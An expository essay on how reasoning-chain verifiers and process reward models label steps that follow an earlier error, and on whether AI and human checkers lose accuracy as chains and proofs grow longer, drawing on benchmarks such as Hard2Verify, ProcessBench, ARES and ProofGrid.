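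A judge also has to check what the opponent points to. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems, and debate helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and debate had no effect. Letting the first debater reply made no measurable difference, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round made up for a weaker judge. Replies may matter more when a step depends on distant context, because an opponent can mislead the judge by quoting a definition that no longer applies.

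## Whether a step built on an earlier error counts as wrong

In the debate protocol for long computations, an opponent has to name an entry that is wrong given the entries it depends on. An entry that correctly multiplies a wrong price by the right quantity doesn't qualify, but the *Hard2Verify* annotators would mark it wrong because it rests on a mistake. The first verdict depends on whether the step follows from its premises, and the second on whether the chain has established what the step states. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true.

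The four views on checking differ partly in which question a verifier should answer. PARC's verifier treats a step's premises as correct, while OPV's passes a wrong step if a later one soundly revises it. Steps built on an earlier error are rarely an issue in Lean, because a finished proof can't use an unproved lemma. But anyone who labels ordinary reasoning chains, whether to train a PRM or to test a verifier, needs a rule for the steps after a mistake, and researchers have chosen different rules.

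### Six ways to label one chain

Suppose a hall has 14 rows of 6 seats, and the organisers have sold 30 tickets at £5 each. The question is how many seats are still free and how much money the tickets brought in. A model writes:

1. There are 14 rows of 6 seats, so the number of seats is 14 × 6.
2. 14 × 6 = 74.
3. Ticket holders will fill 30 seats, so 74 − 30 = 44 are free.
4. The tickets brought in 30 × £5 = £150.
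5. Checking the multiplication again, 14 × 6 = 84, so 84 − 30 = 54 seats are free.

Step 2 is wrong. Step 3 subtracts correctly from the wrong number, step 4 doesn't use that number, and step 5 corrects the mistake, so both final answers are right.

| Rule for steps after an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop labelling | right | wrong | no label | no label | no label |
| Leave logical correctness undefined | right | wrong | undefined | undefined | undefined |
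| Mark every later step wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Mark dependent steps wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Label inherited errors separately | right | native error | inherited error | right | right |
| Let correctness resume after a correction | right | wrong | wrong | unclear | right |

Even the label for step 2 is disputable. OPV's rule would pass it because of step 5, but the labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has the opposite rule, that a step is incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it.

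### Stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues used step labels only up to each solution's first error. They did this to keep their experiment simple, not because of a view about later steps. Step labels already had an advantage over outcome labels because they show where a mistake is, and using labels past the first error would have increased that advantage. Stopping there also kept the cost of human labelling similar for the two methods.

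*ProcessBench* also records only the earliest error, and Zheng and colleagues call the correctness of later steps "ambiguous or debatable". If a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra after that may be valid but still rely on the wrong value. Experts often disagreed even about the first error. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The first three experts had all agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept.

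Labels of this kind become scarce late in a long chain. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if the error rate is constant, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. If a model gets 5% of its steps wrong, only about 14% of its chains reach step 40 without an earlier mistake, and only those chains provide a label for step 40. A step that violates a distant definition therefore gets no label if the chain already contains a different error.

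In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a PRM to find the first wrong step and adds a reward for the correct steps before it, so a model gets credit for a good start even if its final answer is wrong. In the seat example, only step 1 could earn that reward.

*AutoPRM* (2024) describes a harsher rule that counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gets the same pattern by labelling prefixes (the chain up to a given step) instead of single steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix is wrong too. This definition is consistent, but it makes the whole seat example wrong even though both answers are right. If these labels were used as step rewards, a model would get no more reward for correcting a mistake than for building on it.

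*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) argues that, in the ideal case, the labels after an error don't affect a solution's score. For example, if the score is a product of step probabilities, a single zero makes the whole product zero. But the argument assumes that a solution with a wrong step always has a wrong answer, which isn't true of the seat example. Real PRMs also rarely give a step a score of exactly zero, and the later labels matter if each step earns its own reward.

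### Treating false facts and bad inferences differently

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a benchmark of 1,002 answers to general-knowledge questions, with 3,360 steps in total. Annotators judged facts and logic separately, and took outside facts as true when judging logic. In one example, an answer gives Texas's population as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct.

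After a logical error, however, REVEAL leaves the logical correctness of later steps undefined. A step that builds on a false fact can be marked correct, while one that builds on a bad inference is not marked either way, though both may follow equally well from what came before. If step 2 of the seat example had been a misremembered fact about the hall, step 3 would count as correct. For training, "undefined" would be equivalent to a missing label for logic, though REVEAL's annotators still check facts in the later steps.

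Separating the two tasks made each one easier, but agreement on logic was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Jacovi and colleagues moved the 18% of answers with the least agreement to a separate set.

### Marking every dependent step wrong

School examiners often give credit for correct work that builds on a wrong earlier result, a practice known as "error carried forward". Pandit and colleagues told the *Hard2Verify* annotators not to give this credit. In their example, step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3, step 2 adds 5 to get 8, and both steps count as wrong. The rule comes from mathematics competitions, where only an entirely correct solution gets full points.

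Step 5 of the seat example would count as correct under the annotators' guidelines, because it follows from the problem. The prompt for AI verifiers is less clear. Under that prompt, a step is also incorrect if it is inconsistent with any previous step, and a correction is always inconsistent with the step it corrects. This ambiguity probably affected few verdicts, since the solutions were finished proofs with little visible trial and error.

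Training labels that mark a step wrong for building on an earlier error would reward a step only if the chain had established it, which is what anyone relying on the result needs. But the penalty for a mistake grows with the number of steps that depend on it. If step 2 of a forty-step chain is wrong and every later step depends on it, 39 steps get a negative label, though 38 of them may follow correctly from their premises.

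*Hard2Verify* has 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Fifty-two annotators spent over 500 hours on the 1,860 steps, with three rounds of review, and marked 780 wrong. The published rates imply that 158 solutions contained an error, so a flawed solution has almost five wrong steps on average. Each flawed solution must have at least one error that doesn't come from an earlier one. Up to 622 of the 780 wrong steps could therefore be inherited, but the labels don't distinguish inherited errors from new ones.

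Here are the scores for five of the 29 verifiers in the test. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1 for steps | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 58.9% |
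| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 16.5% |

The weaker verifiers fail because they accept nearly everything. Llama flagged only 16.5% of the flawed solutions. One native error is enough to make a solution flawed, so accepting inherited errors can't explain Llama's failure. It could explain some of the wrong steps the stronger verifiers missed.

Scores may also depend on how clearly the prompt states the rule. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, asked newer models to list the defects in each *Hard2Verify* solution and cite the steps where they occur. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 for steps with this prompt and 85.3 with the original prompt. With the new prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, well below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with the original prompt. A model that cites only the step where a defect begins will miss every later step that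 inherits the error, which may explain part of this gap. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120B beat Opus and Gemini, and pooling verdicts helped mainly by catching errors that single models had missed.

*LeanPRM* (2026) reports a related mismatch. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its verifier's shortfall on *ProcessBench*, but does not test this directly.

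### Separate labels and partial credit

A trainer who labels inherited errors separately doesn't have to choose between the two questions. The trainer can blame step 2 alone, however far back it is, without treating step 3 as established, but must still decide how much credit to give step 3. Full credit would reward reasoning that is only locally valid. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters often contradicted itself after training on process rewards alone. Its score for the validity of whole chains was 0.22, compared with 0.60 when the final answer made up a tenth of the reward. The model is very small and GPT-4o classified its errors, so this is only weak evidence about larger models.

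In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give partial credit to steps that depend on an earlier error. Their method starts from a list of conditions that a solution must establish and a record of which conditions depend on which. A language model reads the finished chain and notes when a step establishes, breaks or repairs a condition. Each established condition adds 1/M to a progress score, where M is the number of conditions. An established condition that depends on a broken one adds only e^(−λd)/M, where d is the number of links to the nearest broken condition and λ controls how fast credit shrinks as d grows. A step's reward is the change it makes in the progress score.

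The seat example has three conditions: the number of seats, the number of free seats (which depends on it) and the ticket money. If λ is 1 and the language model accepts the subtraction in step 3, steps 1 and 2 get no reward, step 3 gets e⁻¹/3 (about 0.12) and step 4 gets 0.33. Step 5 gets about 0.54 because it corrects the number of seats, which also restores full credit for the free seats. The rewards add up to 1, the same as for a chain with no mistake, so a model can't raise its total reward by making errors and then correcting them. The published experiments mostly cap the reward for a single step, which weakens this guarantee.

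On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the method raised success rates by up to 10 percentage points over GiGPO, which credits steps according to how many turns remain. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues replaced the dependency graph with a single chain, in which each condition depends on all the earlier ones. This is evidence against marking every step after an error wrong, though most of it comes from tasks unlike proofs.

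### Letting correctness resume after a correction

Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the First Error* that labels which stop at the first error leave PRMs unprepared for models that correct themselves. They tested three open PRMs on solutions with correct final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the solutions with no wrong step, but only 88% of those that contained a mistake and its correction. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd. Missing labels can't be the whole explanation, because Math-Shepherd's training data includes labels for steps after an error. The test also assumes that a corrected solution should pass, and the conventions differ on that point.

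Their own labels mark a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake ("error propagation") and as right if it corrects the mistake, however late, or begins a sound new approach ("error cessation"). Step 4 of the seat example does none of these things, so neither rule clearly covers it and the labeller has to decide.

Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on 1.7 million labelled samples and used it to choose among 64 solutions per problem. The chosen solution had the right answer for 81.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 77.8% for the best rival PRM.

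A second experiment separated the effect of the rules from that of the amount of data. The PRM scored 79.2% with labels for every step and 78.0% when the same solutions were cut off at the first error. Adding more shortened solutions until the number of labels matched also gave 79.2%. On the 2024 AIME competition, full labels beat both alternatives by only one or two problems out of 30. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from getting more labels out of each solution.

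### How ARES drops unsupported claims

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, developed a method called ARES that detects inherited errors without tracing links between steps. It uses an entailment model, which is a language model that estimates the probability that a claim follows from given premises. A chain consists of base claims, which come with the problem, and m derived claims. One run works like this:

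1. Keep each base claim with a set probability, which was 95% in the main experiments.
2. Ask the entailment model how likely the first derived claim is to follow from the claims kept so far. Suppose it answers 0.8.
3. Keep that claim with probability 0.8.
4. Judge the next claim using only the claims kept so far, and continue to the end of the chain.

ARES does N such runs and averages the probabilities for each claim. A claim counts as an error if its average is below a threshold.

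Suppose the entailment model gives step 2 of the seat example a probability of 0.2, and every run keeps the facts in the problem. About one run in five then keeps step 2. Step 3 follows only in those runs, so its score is also about 0.2. Step 4 doesn't need step 2, so it scores close to 1.

The number of runs has to satisfy

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

for all m averages to be within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both 0.1, ten claims need 265 runs and fifty claims need 346, so longer chains require only slightly more runs. The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the entailment model accepts 14 × 6 = 74, more runs will just make ARES's estimate of the wrong verdict more precise.

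### The missing rule

You et al. created ClaimTrees to test ARES on inherited errors. It is a set of artificial chains that derive one symbol from another using stated rules. Each flawed chain uses a rule that wasn't stated. In one example, the rules lead from D8 to AZ through several other symbols, and another rule leads from SG to C6, but no rule leads from AZ to SG. The comparison method here, Entail-Prev, judges each claim using all earlier claims.

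| Claim | ARES | Entail-Prev | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. VD gives H3 | 0.79 | 1.00 | right |
| 6. H3 gives AZ | 0.82 | 1.00 | right |
| 7. AZ gives SG (no such rule) | 0.00 | 0.00 | wrong |
| 8. SG gives C6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | wrong |

Entail-Prev caught the missing rule but accepted claim 8, because claim 7 supplies SG and the rule from SG to C6 exists. ARES had dropped claim 7, so it could not use SG to derive claim 8. Entail-Prev's verdict on claim 8 is right if the question is whether the step is valid, because the claim follows from the earlier ones.

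You et al. report that ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 89% on chains of up to 50 steps, while other methods fell to 30–40%. Their detailed results differ slightly from this summary. The version of ARES that always keeps the base claims scored 87% at five steps, and the other methods scored between 34% and 50% at 50 steps. All these scores come from runs with GPT-4o-mini. The last row below is calculated for a hypothetical checker that judges every step perfectly against the earlier ones and so accepts every inherited error.

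| Macro-F1 by number of steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES, keeping all base claims | 87% | 94% | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| Model judging the whole chain at once | 80% | 75% | 59% | 48% | 39% |
| Entail-Prev | 67% | 54% | 44% | 39% | 34% |
| Imaginary perfect local checker | 67% | 52% | 44% | 40% | 38% |

About half the claims are wrong, so a typical 20-step chain has ten right claims, one native error and nine inherited errors. The imaginary checker catches the native error and accepts the other 19 claims. Its F1 is 69% for right claims and 18% for wrong ones, which averages to 44%.

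Entail-Prev's scores are very close to the imaginary checker's at every length up to 30 steps. Its decline therefore comes almost entirely from the labelling rule, because longer chains have more inherited errors for each native one. It doesn't show that the model lost track of the argument. The model that judged whole chains may have lost track, since it did much better than the imaginary checker on short chains but no better at 50 steps.

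### Small gains on more realistic chains

ARES's advantage was much smaller on PRMBench, where a language model planted errors in correct mathematical solutions, and on DeltaBench, which has long chains written by reasoning models. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 64.0% on PRMBench and 70.8% on DeltaBench, compared with 59.6% and 69.9% for Entail-Prev. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Entail-Prev was slightly ahead on both.

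The two methods differ more when only the last step counts. In a test by You and colleagues, each method was used to choose between a correct PRMBench solution and a version with planted errors. Based on the last step's score alone, ARES picked the correct solution 66% of the time. Entail-Prev did so 24% of the time, since a last step can follow from a wrong one. When the scores of all the steps were averaged, Entail-Prev picked correctly 79% of the time and ARES 73%.

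You and colleagues explain the small gains by saying that errors spread less in natural chains and that annotators don't always label the ones that do. One of their experiments supports the first explanation, because ARES and Entail-Prev did about equally well when no later step used the inserted false claims. If the second is right, the benchmarks understate ARES's performance, because it loses points whenever it flags an inherited error that the annotators left unmarked. Errors may spread more in difficult proofs than in these benchmarks, since flawed *Hard2Verify* solutions average almost five wrong steps, but You and colleagues didn't test ARES on those.

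## Whether AI verifiers lose accuracy because chains are long

In the ARES tests, one method scored lower on longer chains mainly because those chains had more inherited errors. Scores can also fall simply because a longer chain gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Before attributing a drop in score to distant context, we need to know how much the score would have dropped anyway.

### How small mistakes add up

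If a verifier judges each step of a sound proof correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts all n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 37%. Here are the chances of passing for other error rates and lengths:

| Good steps wrongly rejected | 30 steps | 100 steps | 840 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 37% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 90% | 43% |
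| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 92% |

In this calculation, step 100 is no harder to check than step 1, so accuracy on whole proofs falls with length even if the verifier handles distant premises as well as nearby ones. To show that distance reduces accuracy, a study has to find that p is lower for steps whose premises are further back.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives a similar formula for flawed proofs. To name the first error, at line j, the verifier has to accept the j − 1 good lines before it and then reject the bad one. If the verifier rejects a good line with probability f and misses the error with probability m, it succeeds with probability (1 − f)ʲ⁻¹(1 − m). With f at 0.1% and m at 1%, it finds a first error at line 100 about 90% of the time.

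A verifier that gives only a yes-or-no verdict can become more likely to reject a flawed proof as the proof gets longer, because a false alarm on a good line also leads to a rejection. For example, a verifier that misses half of all errors and wrongly rejects 1% of good lines will reject 54% of ten-line proofs whose only error is in the last line, and 82% of such hundred-line proofs. The additional rejections come from false alarms. The effect of length on a benchmark score therefore depends on how many of the proofs are sound and whether the verifier has to locate the error.

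The formula pⁿ also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a verifier never errs on half of the proofs and wrongly rejects 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it passes 57% of sound hundred-step proofs instead of the 37% given by pⁿ. Real scores may therefore decline more slowly than pⁿ even if mistakes do accumulate.

### Longer chains are usually harder chains

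*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence of a decline in accuracy. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 long chains that reasoning models wrote for problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has 13,246. The researchers divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and annotators with postgraduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors.

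Verifiers did badly at finding the wrong sections in reasoning chains. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8%. It found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were actually wrong. Critic models did noticeably worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The scores of process reward models (PRMs) varied less with length but were lower overall.

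He et al. suggest that PRMs are steadier because they score sections in order instead of processing the whole chain at once. But a PRM that scores the last section also has the whole chain as input. A simpler explanation is that the six PRMs' scores had little room to fall, since their overall F1 scores were between 2% and 29%.

The critics' decline is hard to interpret too. A critic that catches half of all wrong sections and wrongly flags a tenth of the good ones would have an average F1 of about 44% on chains of 5 sections with one wrong section, but about 23% on chains of 30 sections with one wrong section. Its score falls even though it judges each section equally well, because the longer chains contain more good sections that it can wrongly flag. Longer DeltaBench chains may also contain more errors, which would offset some of this effect.

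Problem difficulty is another likely cause. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that longer solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, were less often correct, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. The correlation disappeared among solutions that followed the same plan and differed only in the length of the write-up. The model wrote more on its harder attempts. That study is about solving problems, not checking solutions, but the chains in DeltaBench came from the same kind of model, and the long ones probably tend to come from harder problems.

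In DeltaBench, length, difficulty and probably the number of errors therefore vary together, and the annotations don't record how far back a section's premises lie, so the decline can't be attributed to dependence on distant premises. The models tested are also out of date. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.8% in the original test and about 70% on DeltaBench in the later ARES experiments, probably in large part because the ARES scoring also gave credit for accepting good steps.

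*AgentProcessBench* (2026) finds a similar pattern with newer models judging the steps of AI agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy was 4 to 13 percentage points lower on single steps and 11 to 22 points lower at locating the first error, depending on the model. Accumulated mistakes can explain why the second drop is larger, since a verifier must judge all the earlier steps correctly to locate the first error, but they can't explain the first drop. Either the steps in long records were harder to judge, or the models judged them less well because the records were long, and the comparison doesn't show which. Gemini lost a lot of accuracy on long records when it answered directly but stayed fairly stable when it could reason first, which hints that the problem can be partly fixed.

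### Short proofs with exact answers

Formal proofs make better test material because a program can determine which lines are wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, uses a small natural deduction language called NDL. Each line gives a conclusion, the rule that produced it and the statements the rule was applied to. Braces mark scope, as indentation does in Fitch's proofs, so using a case assumption after the case has closed is a definite error.

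In the main checking task, 24 models each judged 300 proofs, half of them sound. The proofs average 31 lines, and 90% have fewer than 50. A theorem prover generated 38 of them, some with planted errors. Language models generated the rest, some with mistakes that were not planted. To get credit for rejecting a flawed proof, a model had to identify the first error and its type. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94%, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 92%, and GPT-4o scored 23%.

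The ten best models were only slightly less accurate on longer proofs, and the strongest stayed above 80% in every length band. Some of the other fourteen lost more accuracy, but the drop was still modest.

This is much gentler than the simple prediction with p = 0.99, under which a verifier would pass 90% of sound ten-line proofs and 61% of sound fifty-line ones. But with p = 0.999 the figures are 99% and 95%, which would look almost flat on a plot. The results show that the best models make very few mistakes per line, but those mistakes may still add up as proofs get longer.

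In another of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tasks, a model restores hidden formulas and rule names in a proof. With a couple of exceptions, the fourteen weaker models' accuracy fell to nearly zero by the time proofs reached 30 to 35 lines. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the same explanation for the contrast between the two tasks. Filling a gap correctly is harder than recognising a correct line, so the error rate per item is higher. A model that gets 1% of items wrong completes a 60-item task without error 55% of the time, compared with 94% for a model that gets 0.1% wrong.

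### Citing a lemma from far back

A second set of 300 proofs comes closer to testing distance. These average 87 steps, and a theorem prover wrote them all. Each step names up to five earlier statements that it follows from, so lemma 35 might cite lemma 5, lemma 2 and premise 12. The researchers replaced some names with the formulas they stood for and added irrelevant citations to some steps. A verifier has to look up each cited statement, check that it is available, and decide whether the new statement follows. In 53 of the proofs, the researchers changed a step to make it wrong.

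Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% on this set. Accuracy again depended very little on length for the top twelve models, though the plot leaves out 15 unusually long proofs. Many steps in a long proof of this kind cite statements from much earlier, so the result is good evidence that a strong model can use a distant premise when the writer has named it. Finding an unnamed premise in ordinary prose is a different task. Apart from the 15 long ones, the proofs also have hardly any nested assumptions, so they seldom test whether a model notices that an assumption no longer applies.

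The overall scores obscure some weakness on flawed proofs, because 247 of the 300 proofs are sound. A verifier that accepted every proof would score 82%, and GPT-5.2 scored only 84%. On the flawed proofs alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro located 88% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.5 located 75% and GPT-5.2 located 64%. There are only 53 flawed proofs, so it would be difficult to tell whether verifiers get worse at locating errors as proofs get longer.

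Arkoudas and Batzoglou leave for future work whether errors depend on how far back a cited result was derived or how deeply assumptions are nested. A program could measure both in their proofs, so this seems like one of the easier gaps to close.

### What happens at 800 lines

The scores don't stay steady indefinitely. A third set has 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, averaging about 216 temporary assumptions each. A typical assumption is nested inside four or five others. All 50 proofs were sound until the researchers planted exactly one error in each of nine. The table compares the three sets.

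| Proofs | Average length | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short proofs | 31 lines | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Mostly flat proofs | 87 steps | 96% | 93% | 84% |
| Long, deeply nested proofs | 839 lines | 48% | 65% | 64% |

GPT-5.4, the only other model that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried on the long set, scored 44%. When the models only had to say whether each proof was sound, they scored between 48% and 69%, still well below the 82% that a verifier would get by accepting every proof, so they must have rejected many sound proofs. With 50 proofs, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

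A constant error rate per line could produce this apparent collapse, even if the models were no worse at line 800 than at line 8. Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead take it as a sign that the models can't reliably pick out the structure of such proofs. A verifier that wrongly rejects one good line in 1,000 would pass 97% of sound 31-line proofs but only 43% of sound 839-line ones. If it also rejected all nine flawed proofs, it would be right about 53% of the long set, which is near the middle of the real scores.

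The second set gives a reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted none of the flawed proofs there, so its 98% score for yes-or-no verdicts implies about six false alarms on the 247 sound ones, or roughly one per 3,500 steps. At that rate, it would have judged about 83% of the long proofs correctly, but it managed only 52%. The lines of the long proofs were apparently harder for it to judge. Possible reasons include the nesting, the language's detailed rules (which the flat proofs don't use), and a greater distance between a line and its premises, but the three sets differ in too many ways to tell.

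Newer models may handle longer chains before they fail, but the calculation applies to any verifier with a fixed error rate. Reducing false alarms from one in 1,000 lines to one in 10,000 would raise the pass rate for a sound 839-line proof from 43% to 92%. This would look like a great advance in handling long arguments, but it could come entirely from judging single lines better.

### Errors that a model recognises when it sees them alone

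The models also wrote proofs for ProofGrid, and many failed because of elementary mistakes. In one, GPT-5.2 concluded from "A16 or A15" that A15 is true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one bad inference from each logically faulty proof by nine leading models, and asked the model that had written the proof whether the conclusion followed from the statements it had cited. The models rejected all 928 inferences and gave counterexamples. On a scale of difficulty from 1 (trivial) to 5, every model's average rating was below 2.

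So these mistakes came from something about writing a whole proof, not from an inability to judge the inference. The amount of text may have been the cause, but the model was also searching for a proof, and that alone could explain a careless step. The test also included only bad inferences, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. It doesn't measure how often the models reject good inferences shown in isolation, which is the most damaging kind of error when checking long, sound proofs.

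Their judgements were also erratic during checking. GPT-5 correctly objected to a step in one proof for skipping the removal of a double negation, then accepted a step with the same fault in another proof. Such mistakes look more like the occasional random slips in the pⁿ calculation than a fixed misunderstanding of a rule.

### Following a chain and noticing a conflict

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, varied chain length more cleanly, because every link was equally difficult and there was no irrelevant text. They gave sixteen open-weight models, with up to 27 billion parameters, chains of rules such as "if X₀ then X₁" and "if X₁ then X₂", with random strings as names. The models were told that the first statement was true and had to say whether the last was true, false or indeterminate. The chains had 1 to 128 links, with 20 trials at each length.

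Most models' accuracy stayed at or near 100% up to 64 links. At 128 links, the two weakest scored 85% and 70%, and most of the others scored 100%. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each link, it would complete a 128-link chain without an error 28% of the time.

This weakens the idea that models lose accuracy simply because a chain is long, but the test has a flaw. The correct answer was always "true", so a model that ignored the chain and always answered "true" would have scored 100%. The models also had only to follow a chain of valid rules, not find a faulty link as a verifier does.

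In the second phase, the researchers kept the chain at four links and mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules, which increased the total length and the distance between relevant rules. Most models were stable up to 32 irrelevant rules, after which some declined. One version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, while several other models stayed at 100% with 128. The correct answer was again always "true".

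The third phase is the most relevant to broken commitments. The researchers took a five-link chain and added a statement that contradicted its third statement, X₂, which made "indeterminate" the correct answer. To notice the conflict, a model had to work out that X₂ followed from the rules. The seven models trained mainly to follow instructions scored at or near zero, usually because they answered "true". The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

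Islam and colleagues call contradiction the sharpest failure in their tests, though they acknowledge that their prompt did not include an instruction to answer "indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer, and some models may have given it after noticing the conflict.

Length wasn't the cause, because most models took this test only with a single irrelevant rule, or about eight statements in all. Putting the contradiction before the chain instead of after it did change some scores. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 caught 90% of contradictions placed at the end and 55% of those placed at the beginning. But two of the larger reasoning models did better with the contradiction at the beginning, so distance didn't consistently lower accuracy here.

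### More text around the same problem

Adding text around an unchanged problem isolates the effect of length more directly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models this way on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though they could retrieve all the relevant information and the inputs were within their claimed length limits.

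The most informative test there placed all the relevant evidence immediately before the question, and performance still fell by a similar amount. This separates the effect of length from that of distance better than any of the verifier benchmarks do, and it points to length as the cause. The drop was smaller when the model repeated the relevant evidence before solving the problem. However, the models were solving problems rather than checking steps, so it is still unclear whether length reduces a verifier's accuracy as much when the premises are on the line above the step it is judging.

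In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) varied the position of relevant information as well as the length of the input. They placed the sentences needed to solve short reasoning problems, such as working out who is youngest from two comparisons, at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. The inputs filled between 6% and 100% of each model's context window, which is the most text it can process at once. The six open models had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

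When the input filled up to half the context window, models did worst with the relevant sentences in the middle ("lost in the middle"). In fuller windows, placing those sentences at the beginning helped less, and accuracy rose the closer they were to the end. This is an effect of distance, since the problem stayed the same and only its position changed.

Each problem also came with a simpler question that a model could answer by finding one of the sentences. When a model answered this question correctly, the position of the sentences made little difference to its reasoning. Distance therefore seems to make information harder to find, but to have much less effect on what a model can infer from it once found. This suggests that the risk for a verifier is failing to collect the premises of a step.

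The effect may be small for a typical reasoning chain. The shortest inputs in this study for a model with a 128,000-token window were about 7,700 tokens, well above the DeltaBench average. A definition forty lines back is usually only about a thousand tokens away. Veseli and colleagues also used models from 2024 and early 2025. They always kept the relevant sentences together, whereas a step in a proof may need one premise from the beginning and another from the middle.

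*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports the sharpest decline for models that act as judges. Four reward models each read a long document and chose the better of two answers to a question about it. Most did well when the document had fewer than 1,000 tokens, and one was right almost every time on simple question answering. By 4,000 tokens all four were below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and they never consistently recovered at lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

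Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on long-form reasoning at 128,000 tokens. Losing track of the document can't fully explain a score that low, because a judge guessing at random would be right about half the time. Tang and colleagues report that the models often failed to answer in the required format or gave explanations that contradicted their own choices. The 150 test items at each length also came from different documents and questions, so difficulty may have changed along with length. The study shows that these judges were unreliable on long inputs, but not how much of that was due to relevant passages being far away.

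Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge long inputs, which raised its average score across their benchmark from 31.3% to 43.9%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. Even the trained model scored only 6.4 percentage points above the 37.5% expected from guessing.

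## Whether human checkers lose track of long arguments

People label the steps in benchmarks such as *Hard2Verify*, and people usually decide whether to believe a new proof. If human readers also lose track of premises in long arguments, some of those labels and decisions will be wrong. Philosophers worried about this problem long before anyone tried to measure it.

### Memory in a long deduction

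In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, René Descartes distinguished intuition, which grasps a truth at once, from deduction, which reaches a conclusion through a continuous movement of thought. He compared a long deduction to a chain. We can know that the last link is connected to the first without seeing every link at once, but only if we remember going through them. In a passage Gaukroger quotes in *Descartes' Conception of Inference*, Descartes says he ran through a series of relations many times, until he could pass from the first to the last so quickly that he hardly relied on memory. He also advised writing down anything that has to be remembered.

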